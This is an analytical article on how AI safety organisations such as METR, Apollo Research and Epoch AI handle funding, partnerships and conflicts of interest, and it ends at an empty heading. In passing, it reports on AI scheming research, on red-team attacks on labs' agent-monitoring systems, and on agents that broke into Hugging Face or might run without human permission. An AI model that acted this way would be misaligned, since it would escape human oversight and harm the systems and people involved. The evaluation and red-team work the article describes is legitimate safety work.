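# How AI safety research organisations choose funders and partners and manage conflicts of interest

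## Who pays for AI safety research, and what a conflict of interest is

AI safety research organisations study what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and whether their developers' precautions work. Some are charities, some are companies and some are part of governments. All of them need money, and many also need things money alone can't buy, such as access to a model before its release. Much of this support comes from the companies that build the systems, or from governments and donors with their own stake in the findings. How each organisation handles these ties partly determines how far readers can trust its results.

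### The organisations

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI model or review its developer's safety claims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it does research and builds tools to prevent catastrophically dangerous AI systems. It concentrates on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

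Forecasting and data groups measure the field as a whole. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, gathers data on AI models and hardware, builds benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) and publishes most of its findings, as its director Jaime Sevilla describes in *What is Epoch?* (2025).

Grantmakers pay for much AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser. It has directed over $4 billion in grants across all its causes since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are*. Its founding and largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving does the work a foundation's staff would normally do.

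Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and pay others to help. The AI Security Institute donates to METR and also works with it as a partner. The European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, pays METR under a contract for technical assistance.

### The forms of support

Each form of support gives the giver a different hold on the recipient.

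| Form | What it is | What the giver could withdraw | What the giver could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | A gift for any part of the recipient's mission | The next grant | Little beyond general reports on progress |
| Restricted grant | A gift for one named project | Later instalments, or the next grant | A say in the question, budget and timetable |
| Commissioned work | Work a client orders and pays for under a contract | Further orders | Early sight of drafts, secrecy, ownership of the product |
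| In-kind support | Free model use, computing credits or staff time | The supply, perhaps at short notice | Limits on what the recipient does with it |
| Access to an unreleased model | Use of a model, or information about it, before the public has it | Access to this model or the next one | Secrecy, review before publication, limits on testing |
| Gift through a donor-advised fund | Money a donor has irrevocably given to a charitable account and later recommends for a recipient | Future recommendations | Anonymity, or use for one project |

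An unrestricted grant usually puts little pressure on the recipient until it comes up for renewal, and that pressure grows with the donor's share of the budget. The gifts of $70,000 or more listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to roughly $50 million since 2022, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving. A recipient may keep such a large donor's wishes in mind even if the donor asks for nothing. Restricted grants shape the work more openly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, which determined what some of its researchers would work on, though not what they would find.

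Commissioned work often produces both private and public results. Epoch AI has written short private reports for clients such as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, and then released the data it collected for them. Epoch AI also uses its profits from clients to subsidise its public research, so losing a large client would hurt that research too. Evaluators differ on whether to sell their services to AI companies. Apollo Research generally asks for a market-rate fee, whereas METR has not accepted funding from AI companies.

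METR accepts help in kind from AI companies. It uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure the use of a model. A list of donors and amounts can miss this support, but an organisation that relies on free model use for its daily work would have to find the money or do less if companies stopped providing it.

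Access to unreleased models is harder still to replace, since only the developer has the model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, described informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others in which METR had some non-public access and computing credits, but no formal commitment that access would continue. Access also brings confidentiality obligations. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which cover non-public access as well as METR's relationships with AI companies and its funding.

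Donor-advised funds raise a smaller problem, because they can obscure who gave the money. Epoch AI names the donors of the three listed gifts it marks as coming through such funds, but a donor can often ask the fund to keep their name from the recipient. Large grantmakers also use these funds. *Governance*, a page from before Open Philanthropy changed its name, listed donor-advised funds among the entities that commonly award the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. The body that sends the money may therefore not be the one that chose the recipient.

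### The basic difficulty

The people who know most about the newest AI systems work for the companies that build them. Epoch AI says it exists partly because, by default, a few insiders hold most of the information, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. Epoch AI can narrow this gap considerably using public sources, but an evaluator that wants to test a model before release needs the company's cooperation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR's future as an auditor depended partly on whether companies would be "keen to work with us".

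Companies are another source of money, and an example from medicine shows how hard it can be to give up. In 2006 the American Academy of Family Physicians worked out what it would cost to refuse all industry funding and concluded that it could not afford to. It expected about $34 million of its $80 million budget to come from the pharmaceutical industry. To keep the same services without industry money, it would have had to raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. The case appears in *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), a chapter by the Institute of Medicine, the US body that then advised on health policy.

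METR's list of foundations and individual donors suggests that an AI evaluator can avoid relying on AI companies for money, at least while philanthropic funding is plentiful. But donors can't replace the companies as a source of information, so an evaluator that turns down a company's money may still need access to its model.

### What a conflict of interest is

*Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement or actions about a primary one. This definition carries over well to AI. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, which for an evaluator is an accurate account of a model's dangers. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition and the wish to do friends a favour. Most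 are legitimate and become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it corrupts more than the other interests.

Because the definition refers to "risk", a conflict exists whether or not it sways anybody. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a conflict even when it publishes a damning report about that developer's model, and its favourable reports may be entirely correct. Saying that someone has a conflict describes their situation without judging their character.

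People with conflicts often object to this and ask critics to look at their record or the quality of their work instead. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the same book, replies that outsiders usually cannot discover motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive and slow. It adds that many of the people who rely on a finding cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage has happened. Policies on conflicts exist to sustain public confidence as well as sound judgement, and a correct result from a compromised setting can fail to persuade. The point about judging findings seems stronger in AI than in medicine, because another laboratory can at least repeat a drug trial, whereas outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model that only the developer and one evaluator have used.

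Medicine also shows why a conflict of interest is not proof of bias. Articles on company-sponsored trials favour the company's product more often than articles on other trials do. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that companies may pay only for trials they expect to succeed, which would explain the difference without bias. This explanation fits less well with another of its findings, that company-sponsored reviews of the evidence are more likely to reach favourable conclusions even when their own results are unfavourable. Choosing promising products would not explain why a review's conclusions differ from its results.

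Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies chapter measures severity by the likelihood of undue influence and by the harm that would follow. Influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. An evaluator has a lot of discretion because it chooses the tasks, decides how hard to push a model to show what it can do, and judges which results are alarming. Someone counting data centres from satellite images has less. The harm is greater when the judgement affects important decisions and when nobody independent checks it. A short consultation on energy trends and a test that informs the release of a new model may therefore need quite different precautions, even if they bring in the same fee.

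An evaluator that has promised a company secrecy and then finds something the public ought to know has two conflicting duties. The chapter calls this a conflict of obligation, which is different from a conflict of interest. If the evaluator also fears losing access to the next model by speaking up, it has a conflict of interest as well, and even the people involved may find it hard to tell which of the two is keeping them quiet.

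### Organisational and personal conflicts

A conflict of interest can be organisational, arising from the organisation's own funding, contracts, investments or need for access, or personal, arising from one individual's shares, relationships, past employer or job prospects. Epoch AI, for example, invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, because gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That reasoning may be sound, but the investment gives Epoch, which publishes influential figures on AI, a financial interest in how well the industry does. This conflict is organisational because it would exist even if no employee owned shares.

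Personal conflicts of interest go beyond shareholdings. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, also includes family ties and personal affiliations in its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Sector*. The guidelines single out officials who negotiate a future job while still in office. A researcher who tests a company's models while applying to work there is in much the same position.

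The two types overlap when the person with the conflict runs the organisation. If a director holds shares in an AI company and approves a contract with it, the personal conflict is also the organisation's. The remedies still differ, because an organisation can take one employee off a project but cannot take itself off. The Institute of Medicine found organisational conflicts harder to review because the senior people who would review them may owe their reputations to the organisation's financial health. It recommended making the governing board responsible for oversight. A survey published in 2008 found that only 38 percent of the academic medical centres that replied had a policy on the institution's own financial interests.

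### Actual, perceived and potential conflicts

Many policies also separate actual conflicts from perceived ones. Under the OECD guidelines, an official has an actual conflict when their private interests could improperly influence how they perform their duties. The conflict is apparent (or perceived) when their interests seem able to do this but are not, and potential when their interests would create a conflict if they took on certain responsibilities. An evaluator who owns shares in the company she is testing has an actual conflict, however scrupulous she is. If she sold the shares last year but an old web page still lists them, the conflict is only perceived. If she still owns them but is testing another company's models, the conflict is potential.

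The National Academies chapter argues against drawing this contrast at all, because calling some conflicts "actual" suggests that the others do not count until somebody has behaved badly, and because rules about appearances let uninformed suspicion be treated as an accusation. The first objection mostly does not apply to the OECD wording, in which "actual" means only that an interest could influence the work. Once it has done so, the guidelines call it misconduct or abuse of office. The second objection is stronger. Slides from the OECD (2026) partly answer it by basing the test on what a reasonable observer could perceive rather than what any critic might allege. The three-way division is still used, and the international standard *Conflict of interest in organizations* (2025) applies it to public, private and non-profit bodies.

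Research groups have good reason to take perceived conflicts seriously, since they have little to offer if nobody believes them, and readers can doubt results without evidence of cheating. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI acknowledged that this exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in OpenAI's results on the benchmark.

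### The order of decisions

An organisation meets these problems in roughly this order. It chooses whom to work with and whether to take payment from the companies it assesses, decides which donors to accept, and then negotiates the terms of each agreement, especially secrecy, ownership, access and the right to publish. It also needs rules for the personal conflicts of its staff, advisers and board, and has to decide what to tell readers about all of this. Standards, laws and voluntary accords may add further requirements. How well any of these safeguards work remains an open question. The early choices limit the later ones. For example, if an evaluator has signed away the right to publish, disclosing its funders does not restore that right.

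## Choosing partners: AI companies, governments, energy firms and investors

Most organisations that want to work with an AI research organisation also have some use for its findings. Epoch AI publishes both the questions it asks before accepting a partner and a list of the partners it has accepted, so outsiders can compare the two. The list includes AI companies, government departments, an energy research institute and investment firms.

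### Epoch AI's six questions

Epoch AI asks six things about a possible partner and project.

- Will the partner make important decisions that affect the course of AI? A retailer that wants help choosing a chatbot would fail here, because its choice matters to almost nobody else.
- Will the project deepen understanding of AI? Epoch AI has firm views on which topics matter, and says these led it to study some trends early, such as whether developers will run out of training data. The question screens out routine work that pays well and teaches nobody anything new.
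- Will the work be public? Epoch AI prefers public results, partly because they reach readers it would not have thought of. That rules out most secret work, with exceptions such as advice to governments on sensitive topics.
- Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence over publishable results? Sponsors who want to approve or soften the conclusions fail this one.
- Can Epoch AI learn from the partner? A client that brings only money does poorly here, while one that knows its own industry and will criticise drafts does well.
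- Is the price at least what industry consultants charge? Epoch AI does not want to subsidise its partners by accident, so it turns away companies looking for cheap research from a charity. The same rule could exclude a small charity or the government of a poor country.

These are preferences, and Epoch AI does not say how it weighs them against one another. An earlier version from June 2025, by Epoch AI's director, had only five questions. Its first question was about understanding rather than decision-makers, and it had no question about editorial independence. The change of order may mean little, but adding editorial independence matters because a public report could have met the earlier criteria even if its sponsor controlled the conclusions.

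Epoch AI's questions about partners leave two gaps. The question about editorial independence covers only publishable results, so a private briefing passes it automatically. Epoch AI also does not ask what the partner stands to gain from one answer rather than another, which is usually the source of a conflict of interest.

### The preference for decision-makers

Epoch AI says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, "especially in government", because they tell it which questions are most urgent and because the work directly serves its mission of informing high-stakes decisions. Officials are more likely to read research they asked for, and they can ask the researchers questions before making a decision. Partners can also supply information that public sources lack.

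Working with AI companies also lets somebody other than the developer check the developer's claims. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites research showing that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. Outsiders can test a model already on sale without its developer's help, but researchers who refuse all contact with the company must rely on its own figures for anything else.

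The main objection to a rule that favours important decision-makers is that the people with the most power over AI usually have the most at stake in what researchers say about it. Google, for example, decides how much to spend on training new models, and it benefits if investors and governments believe that the spending will pay off.

Such partners also gain credibility. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, commissioned Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which argues that developers will probably keep scaling up their models until 2030. By then, on current trends, the computers for training a leading model would cost over $100 billion. Epoch AI considered six things that might stop this growth, including shortages of data, electricity and money, and judged none of them likely to do so before 2030. It added a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own. They probably were,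 since Epoch AI had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of the limits to scaling. But a company can choose researchers whose views it already likes, without needing to influence them. Even if Google DeepMind had no influence on the findings, it got a conclusion that suits its business, published under the name of an independent nonprofit.

People who think AI is advancing too fast also complain that this work may help companies build more capable systems. Epoch AI concedes that many of its projects may do so, including the FrontierMath benchmark it made for OpenAI, its studies of what might hold back larger models, and its research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more computation and data. A hard benchmark helps developers improve a model by showing them where it fails.

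Epoch AI replies that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that as an organisation it is "decidedly neutral" on the question. Some of its projects speed AI up and others slow it down. It says it chooses projects whose primary purpose is to advance public understanding.

This partly answers the worry about capabilities. It gives Epoch AI a reason to turn down a project whose only use is to improve a company's model, and readers know from it not to expect the organisation to take sides. But a benchmark is just as useful to a developer whatever its makers intended. Outsiders also can't check a project's primary purpose, because it is a motive, though they can check whether the results were published. The reply is therefore much more convincing for a public report than for a private consultation, which serves the public mainly by funding other work.

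Neutrality is an even weaker answer to the objection about credibility and money, because an organisation with no opinion on AI progress can still depend on a client. Neutrality about the goal also doesn't mean that every side gets equal help. Epoch AI's list of partners includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but no group that campaigns to slow AI down. The list may leave out engagements under $30,000, and campaigners may never have asked for help. Still, an organisation that prefers powerful partners who can pay consultants' rates will tend to end up with a list like this one.

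### An energy institute

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a nonprofit that does research with more than 450 companies worldwide. It wanted to help energy and technology companies plan for AI's effect on electricity grids, according to *Work with our experts*, a page describing the services Epoch AI sells. Epoch AI says that working with EPRI made its energy research more accurate.

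They published the result as a white paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), whose two principal investigators worked at Epoch AI. At the time, training one leading model drew about 100 to 150 megawatts. The paper forecast that this would exceed 4 gigawatts by 2030, as much as several large power stations produce. It also forecast that total AI data centre capacity in the United States could grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50.

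High forecasts suit the electricity industry, because they help justify new power stations and transmission lines. In a press release for the paper, EPRI (2025) quoted its chief executive calling for new infrastructure and for data centres that can adjust their demand. EPRI already ran a project on such data centres, and the project's founding members included Google, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) had recommended three strategies "to support rapid data center expansion".

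The white paper explains the forecast in enough detail for readers to look for signs of this interest. Epoch AI divided the expected growth in training computation by the expected growth in hardware efficiency and in the length of training, because more efficient chips need less power for the same work and longer training spreads the work over more days. Computation had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Epoch AI assumed that each year efficiency would improve by 33 to 52 percent and training would lengthen by 10 to 20 percent. The median forecast was for power demand to grow 2.6-fold a year, compared with 2.2-fold in the past.

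Most of that difference comes from Epoch AI's judgement that training time, which had been growing by 25 to 50 percent a year, would grow more slowly. Anyone who wanted a higher forecast could have got one by choosing a low number for this growth. Small differences in the yearly rate also compound, so the two ends of Epoch AI's range, 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold growth a year, are a factor of four apart after five years. But Epoch AI gave a plausible reason for expecting a slowdown. Training already took more than 100 days, it argued, and competition pushes companies to finish sooner. It also published its code, so a sceptic can try a different number.

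The headline figure is further evidence against exaggeration. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs in 2030 and warns that the upper end may not be feasible. EPRI used only the bottom of that range in its press release, and has since continued to allow for slower growth. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (EPRI, 2026) estimates that data centres of all kinds will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030. The low estimate assumes that only a quarter of the projects in advanced planning will be running by then.

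The description of the partnership was less clear. The last page of the white paper says that Epoch AI prepared it "under contract to EPRI", but the press release calls it a joint report and does not mention a contract. Someone who read only the press release would not have known that EPRI was paying Epoch AI.

### AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, commissioned Epoch AI to test the mathematical abilities of its model Grok 4. A company that has just launched a model has an obvious use for praise from outside. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* gave xAI some. On a set of medium-hard school competitions Grok 4 scored 88 percent, slightly above the previous record of 85. But the author also called some of xAI's launch charts misleading. xAI had reported scores with a programming tool on competitions meant for solving by hand, and had graded another competition itself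 without much transparency. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Grok 4 scored only 12 or 21 percent, depending on the instructions that another group of testers gave it.

Epoch AI stated that it had full editorial control over this report, which is easy to believe because the report criticises the client's publicity. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, also reached mixed conclusions. The model set what was then a record on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not see it solve Olympiad problems that needed more creativity or more intricate proofs.

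Even when a research organisation controls the text of its report, the client still controls what gets tested and when. xAI asked for a report on mathematics, and companies will presumably ask for reports on things they expect their models to do well. As with drug trials, commissioned evaluations can therefore look too favourable as a group even if each one is honest. A company may also control which version of a model the testers see. The review of AGI forecasting describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking of models. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

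Google DeepMind has also helped design the measurements themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale that rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Google DeepMind supported the work financially, and two of the five authors worked there. Epoch AI now uses the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks Google's models alongside competitors' models.

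The ranking depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better than the method predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test. Adding more image tests would therefore tend to raise Google's models in the ranking, and adding more coding tests would tend to raise Anthropic's. Ho and colleagues ranked an OpenAI model first and published their code, and there's no sign that they favoured Google. But Google DeepMind helped to design the method behind a ranking that includes Google's models, and it remains a partner while Epoch AI chooses benchmarks for the index. It is listed as a partner for 2024/25, 2025 and 2026, and the National Academies count the length of a relationship among the factors that make undue influence more likely.

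### Governments

A government is an attractive partner because it can act on the findings and does not sell AI models, but it has its own interests in the results. A ministry that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer optimistic findings, while a regulator seeking more powers may prefer alarming ones. A government that has already announced a policy will probably want evidence that supports it.

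Epoch AI says it has worked repeatedly with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to inform the department's policy decisions. It also advised the European AI Office in 2026. On its list of partners, Epoch AI describes this work only as "consultations" and "technical consultations", without saying what it advised. It says it cannot reveal details of upcoming regulation. This limit is reasonable because companies could exploit early news of a rule, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the advice was sound or whether the government used it fairly.

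Epoch AI guards against becoming a government's advocate mainly through a rule against lobbying and policy recommendations, though it will still point out a policy's consequences. Suppose a government plans a law that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Epoch AI says it might estimate how many developers the law would affect, and point out that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small. It would not say whether the number ought to be small. The distinction is useful, although a client can still steer the work by asking only about a rule's drawbacks.

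METR is more closely involved in regulation through its technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and the contract provides a small part of its income. METR says the contract supports the Office's approach and technical methods for assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. The Office gets expertise that few organisations have. But METR also carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in which methods the Office adopts. If the Office prefers methods like METR's, AI companies will have more reason to work with METR. METR would gain influence and access from this but no fees, because it does not accept payment for its risk assessments.

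The contract also means that METR works with both a regulator and the companies it regulates. METR sees confidential information from AI companies, and those companies may worry about what it shares with the Office. METR might also find it awkward to criticise rules that it helped to shape. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, so METR could probably afford to lose it, which makes this conflict milder than it would be for an organisation that depended on government work.

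### Investors

Investors can profit directly from learning something before others do. Epoch AI's partner list says it consulted for AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it also did research for Sequoia Capital Global Equities on trends in scaling up reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. Epoch AI names Bridgewater and Sequoia among the current and former clients of a service that answers questions within 24 hours and offers AI market forecasts "to guide business decision-making".

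Epoch AI's partnerships with investors are the hardest to reconcile with its stated purpose. It argues that a few insiders should not hold most of the knowledge about AI, yet a private briefing gives one investor knowledge that other people lack. The best defence is that these clients subsidise public research, and that Epoch AI may learn from their questions which trends matter. Large investors are also important decision-makers because they help decide which AI companies get money. But Epoch AI could defend working for almost any rich client in the same way.

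Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* limits some of the harm. The client may use a consultation only for its own internal business and may not pass it on or publicly refer to Epoch AI without permission. Epoch AI keeps ownership of its analyses and may reuse the general lessons its people remember, as long as it does not identify the client as their source. It can therefore put much of what it learns into later public work, in which case the investor has paid only for earlier access.

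The terms also bar clients from giving Epoch AI unpublished information about themselves or their affiliates that could move the price of their shares. Epoch AI and its staff may rely on this promise when investing. This lowers the risk that they trade on a client's secrets, but it does not stop clients from trading on Epoch AI's unpublished findings, which may be what they are paying for. A finding about demand for AI chips, for example, might be worth a lot to an investor who hears it a week before everyone else. An organisation could reduce this problem by releasing findings to everyone at once when they are likely to move share prices.

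### Refusing corporate partners

An organisation can avoid some of these conflicts by refusing corporate partners, but refusing their money is much easier than refusing all contact with them. METR takes no money from AI companies. It says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research and setting standards for evidence about AI risks, and also helps keep the research accurate. Yet METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

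Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm that advised METR, describes a pilot in which METR worked closely with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to each company's models, reviewed unpublished information about their capabilities and safeguards, and wrote a private report for each company. If METR had refused to work with these companies, it would have had to judge the risks using only public models and documents.

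METR's refusal of payment conflicts with Epoch AI's policy of charging consultants' rates to avoid subsidising its partners, because METR gives some very rich companies a valuable assessment for nothing. For a safety assessment, METR's choice seems better, because the public needs an honest result more than a charity needs the fee. A fee that pays for public research is easier to defend for a routine test of a model's mathematics, where the stakes are lower.

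An organisation can also refuse one kind of work instead of a whole class of partner. In June 2025, Epoch AI was still considering whether to test companies' models before release. It expected to gain expertise and closer contact with the companies, but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned. Refusing this work would let Epoch AI keep working with the same companies on projects it could publish. The drawback of refusing is greatest when the confidential information is what the public most needs an independent organisation to see.

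### Three invented offers

An invented example shows how the six questions can conflict. Suppose a small nonprofit uses Epoch AI's questions and has time for only one or two new projects. It receives three offers:

- An energy institute funded by power companies offers $200,000 for a joint public report on how much electricity AI will need.
- An investment fund offers $300,000 for a private briefing on which AI chips will be in demand next year.
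- A government ministry offers $40,000, about half what consultants would charge, for confidential advice on which AI models a planned law should cover.

| Question | Energy institute | Investment fund | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it make important decisions about AI? | To some extent, because power supply limits data centres | To some extent, because it funds AI companies | Yes, it is drafting the law |
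| Will the project deepen understanding? | Yes, with a new forecast | A little, since it mostly applies existing data | Yes, with a new count of affected developers |
| Will the work be public? | Yes | No | No, under the offer as it stands |
| Will the nonprofit have editorial independence? | Yes, if the contract says so | Nothing to publish | Nothing to publish |
| Can it learn from the partner? | Yes, about electricity grids | A little, about what investors want to know | Yes, about how the law would work |
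| Is the price high enough? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ministry does best on the question about important decisions but fails on publication and price. The investment fund pays the most but offers the public the least. The energy institute does reasonably well on all six questions, but its funders would gain from a high forecast. None of the questions covers this, so the nonprofit has to ask about it separately.

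The nonprofit could sensibly accept the energy institute's offer if the contract gives it the final say over the text and lets it publish its data and assumptions. The ministry's offer is also worth taking if the ministry lets the nonprofit publish its estimates once the draft law is public. The low price would then be a deliberate subsidy for better evidence behind a law. The nonprofit should turn down the investment fund unless everyone else can see the findings at the same time. The fund would probably lose interest on those terms, since it was paying to see the findings first.

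## Whether to take payment from the companies being assessed

METR and Apollo Research both test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, sometimes for the same companies. METR refuses payment for this work, while Apollo Research usually charges for it. Both need the companies' cooperation, so a company can put some pressure on either.

### METR's case for refusing payment

According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for testing new models, reviewing companies' own risk reports or investigating incidents, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. It also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

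METR declines payment from the developers whose models it assesses, mainly so that people can trust its evaluations. In its fundraising appeal, *Why donate?*, METR says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy. If a developer pays the people who judge its model safe, readers have a reason to doubt the verdict. By declining the money, METR avoids this doubt without having to prove that the money would not have influenced it.

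Donations also pay for research that AI companies would be unlikely to commission. For example, METR ran a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity.

METR can afford the rule because its donors are generous. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which gathers money from donors for large charitable projects. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A new evaluator without METR's reputation could not count on raising similar sums.

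METR's unpaid work can be critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

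An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic could have endorsed the conclusion without mentioning the survey. But paid evaluators also criticise their clients, as Epoch AI did when it called some of xAI's charts misleading in a report xAI had commissioned. A few critical reports therefore aren't enough to show which rule works better.

### How companies can still influence METR

METR's list of model evaluations has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three without company involvement, on publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR also published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

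Although METR charges nothing, much of its work depends on the continued cooperation of two companies, much as a paid assessor depends on repeat business.

METR has been unusually frank about how its relationships with the companies it assesses affect its judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It let companies drop out without public notice, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting the passages they wanted to remove. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons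 between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary caution. The lack of comparisons is more worrying, because a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which one had the weakest safeguards. METR made these concessions without a fee, so the need for access alone can apparently make an evaluator more accommodating.

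Free tokens for public models are closer to money than free access to unreleased ones, because METR could buy the tokens at the normal price, while nobody sells access to unreleased models. Free tokens may also influence what METR studies, since a researcher who gets one company's model free and has to pay for another's will be tempted to run more experiments on the free one. An evaluator with METR's budget could pay for all its use of public models and accept free use only of unreleased ones. It would still depend on the companies for access, but would no longer receive a subsidy from them.

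An organisation that refuses payment from the companies it assesses still has to compete with them for staff. METR's *Careers* promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", so METR has to raise more money whenever those companies raise their pay. Its researchers can also reasonably expect job offers from companies whose models they test.

The rule may even create the opposite bias, toward alarming findings. METR relies on donors, many of whom presumably give because they think AI could be dangerous. Alarming findings may therefore help it raise money, and its work could seem less urgent after a long run of reassuring ones. METR did agree that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, which is some evidence that it resists this pressure.

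### Apollo Research's case for charging

Apollo Research thinks companies should pay evaluators fairly because it wants evaluation to grow into a working industry, modelled on larger, better-established ones. It generally asks for fees as an interim measure, until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising".

A serious argument for taking payment is that donors can support one METR, but perhaps not enough evaluators to examine every important model throughout its development. If companies expect to pay, evaluators can hire more people as demand grows, and the companies that create the risk cover the cost instead of charities. METR's free assessments might even hold back a paid evaluation industry, since companies have less reason to pay for what a respected nonprofit does for free.

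Apollo Research has four published rules on conflicts of interest:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. A company could not offer a bonus for a favourable result, for example.
- It refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This stops a company from adding a large gift to a modest fee.
- It removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company.
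- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on gifts works only if the fee is a fair price, which is hard to determine when there are few sellers. A company could pay far too much for an evaluation, which would have the same effect as a grant. An evaluator could make this harder by publishing its standard rates and charging every company the same.

Repeat business is a bigger problem. Suppose an evaluator earns $3 million a year by selling four $250,000 assessments to each of three AI companies. If one company leaves, the evaluator loses a third of its income, and few other frontier AI companies could replace that client. None of its fees depends on the result of an assessment, so it complies with the rule on outcomes, but it still has a strong reason to avoid a result that would make a client leave.

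Apollo Research works repeatedly with OpenAI. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. In November 2026, Apollo announced a four-month pilot with OpenAI involving six evaluators. The pilot covers training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and includes public reports.

Apollo Research has good reasons to want to work this closely with a developer. In summaries collected in its *Updates*, it argues that outsiders who test only a finished model come too late. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Apollo Research says the causes arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees to catch such problems.

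Evaluators with close access to a company can produce critical findings. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new weaknesses. METR later did similar work at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and also found new weaknesses. But an evaluator who spends months among a company's staff may start to share their assumptions. If the company also pays the evaluator, the evaluator would lose both income and access in a falling-out.

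### Apollo Research's investors and products

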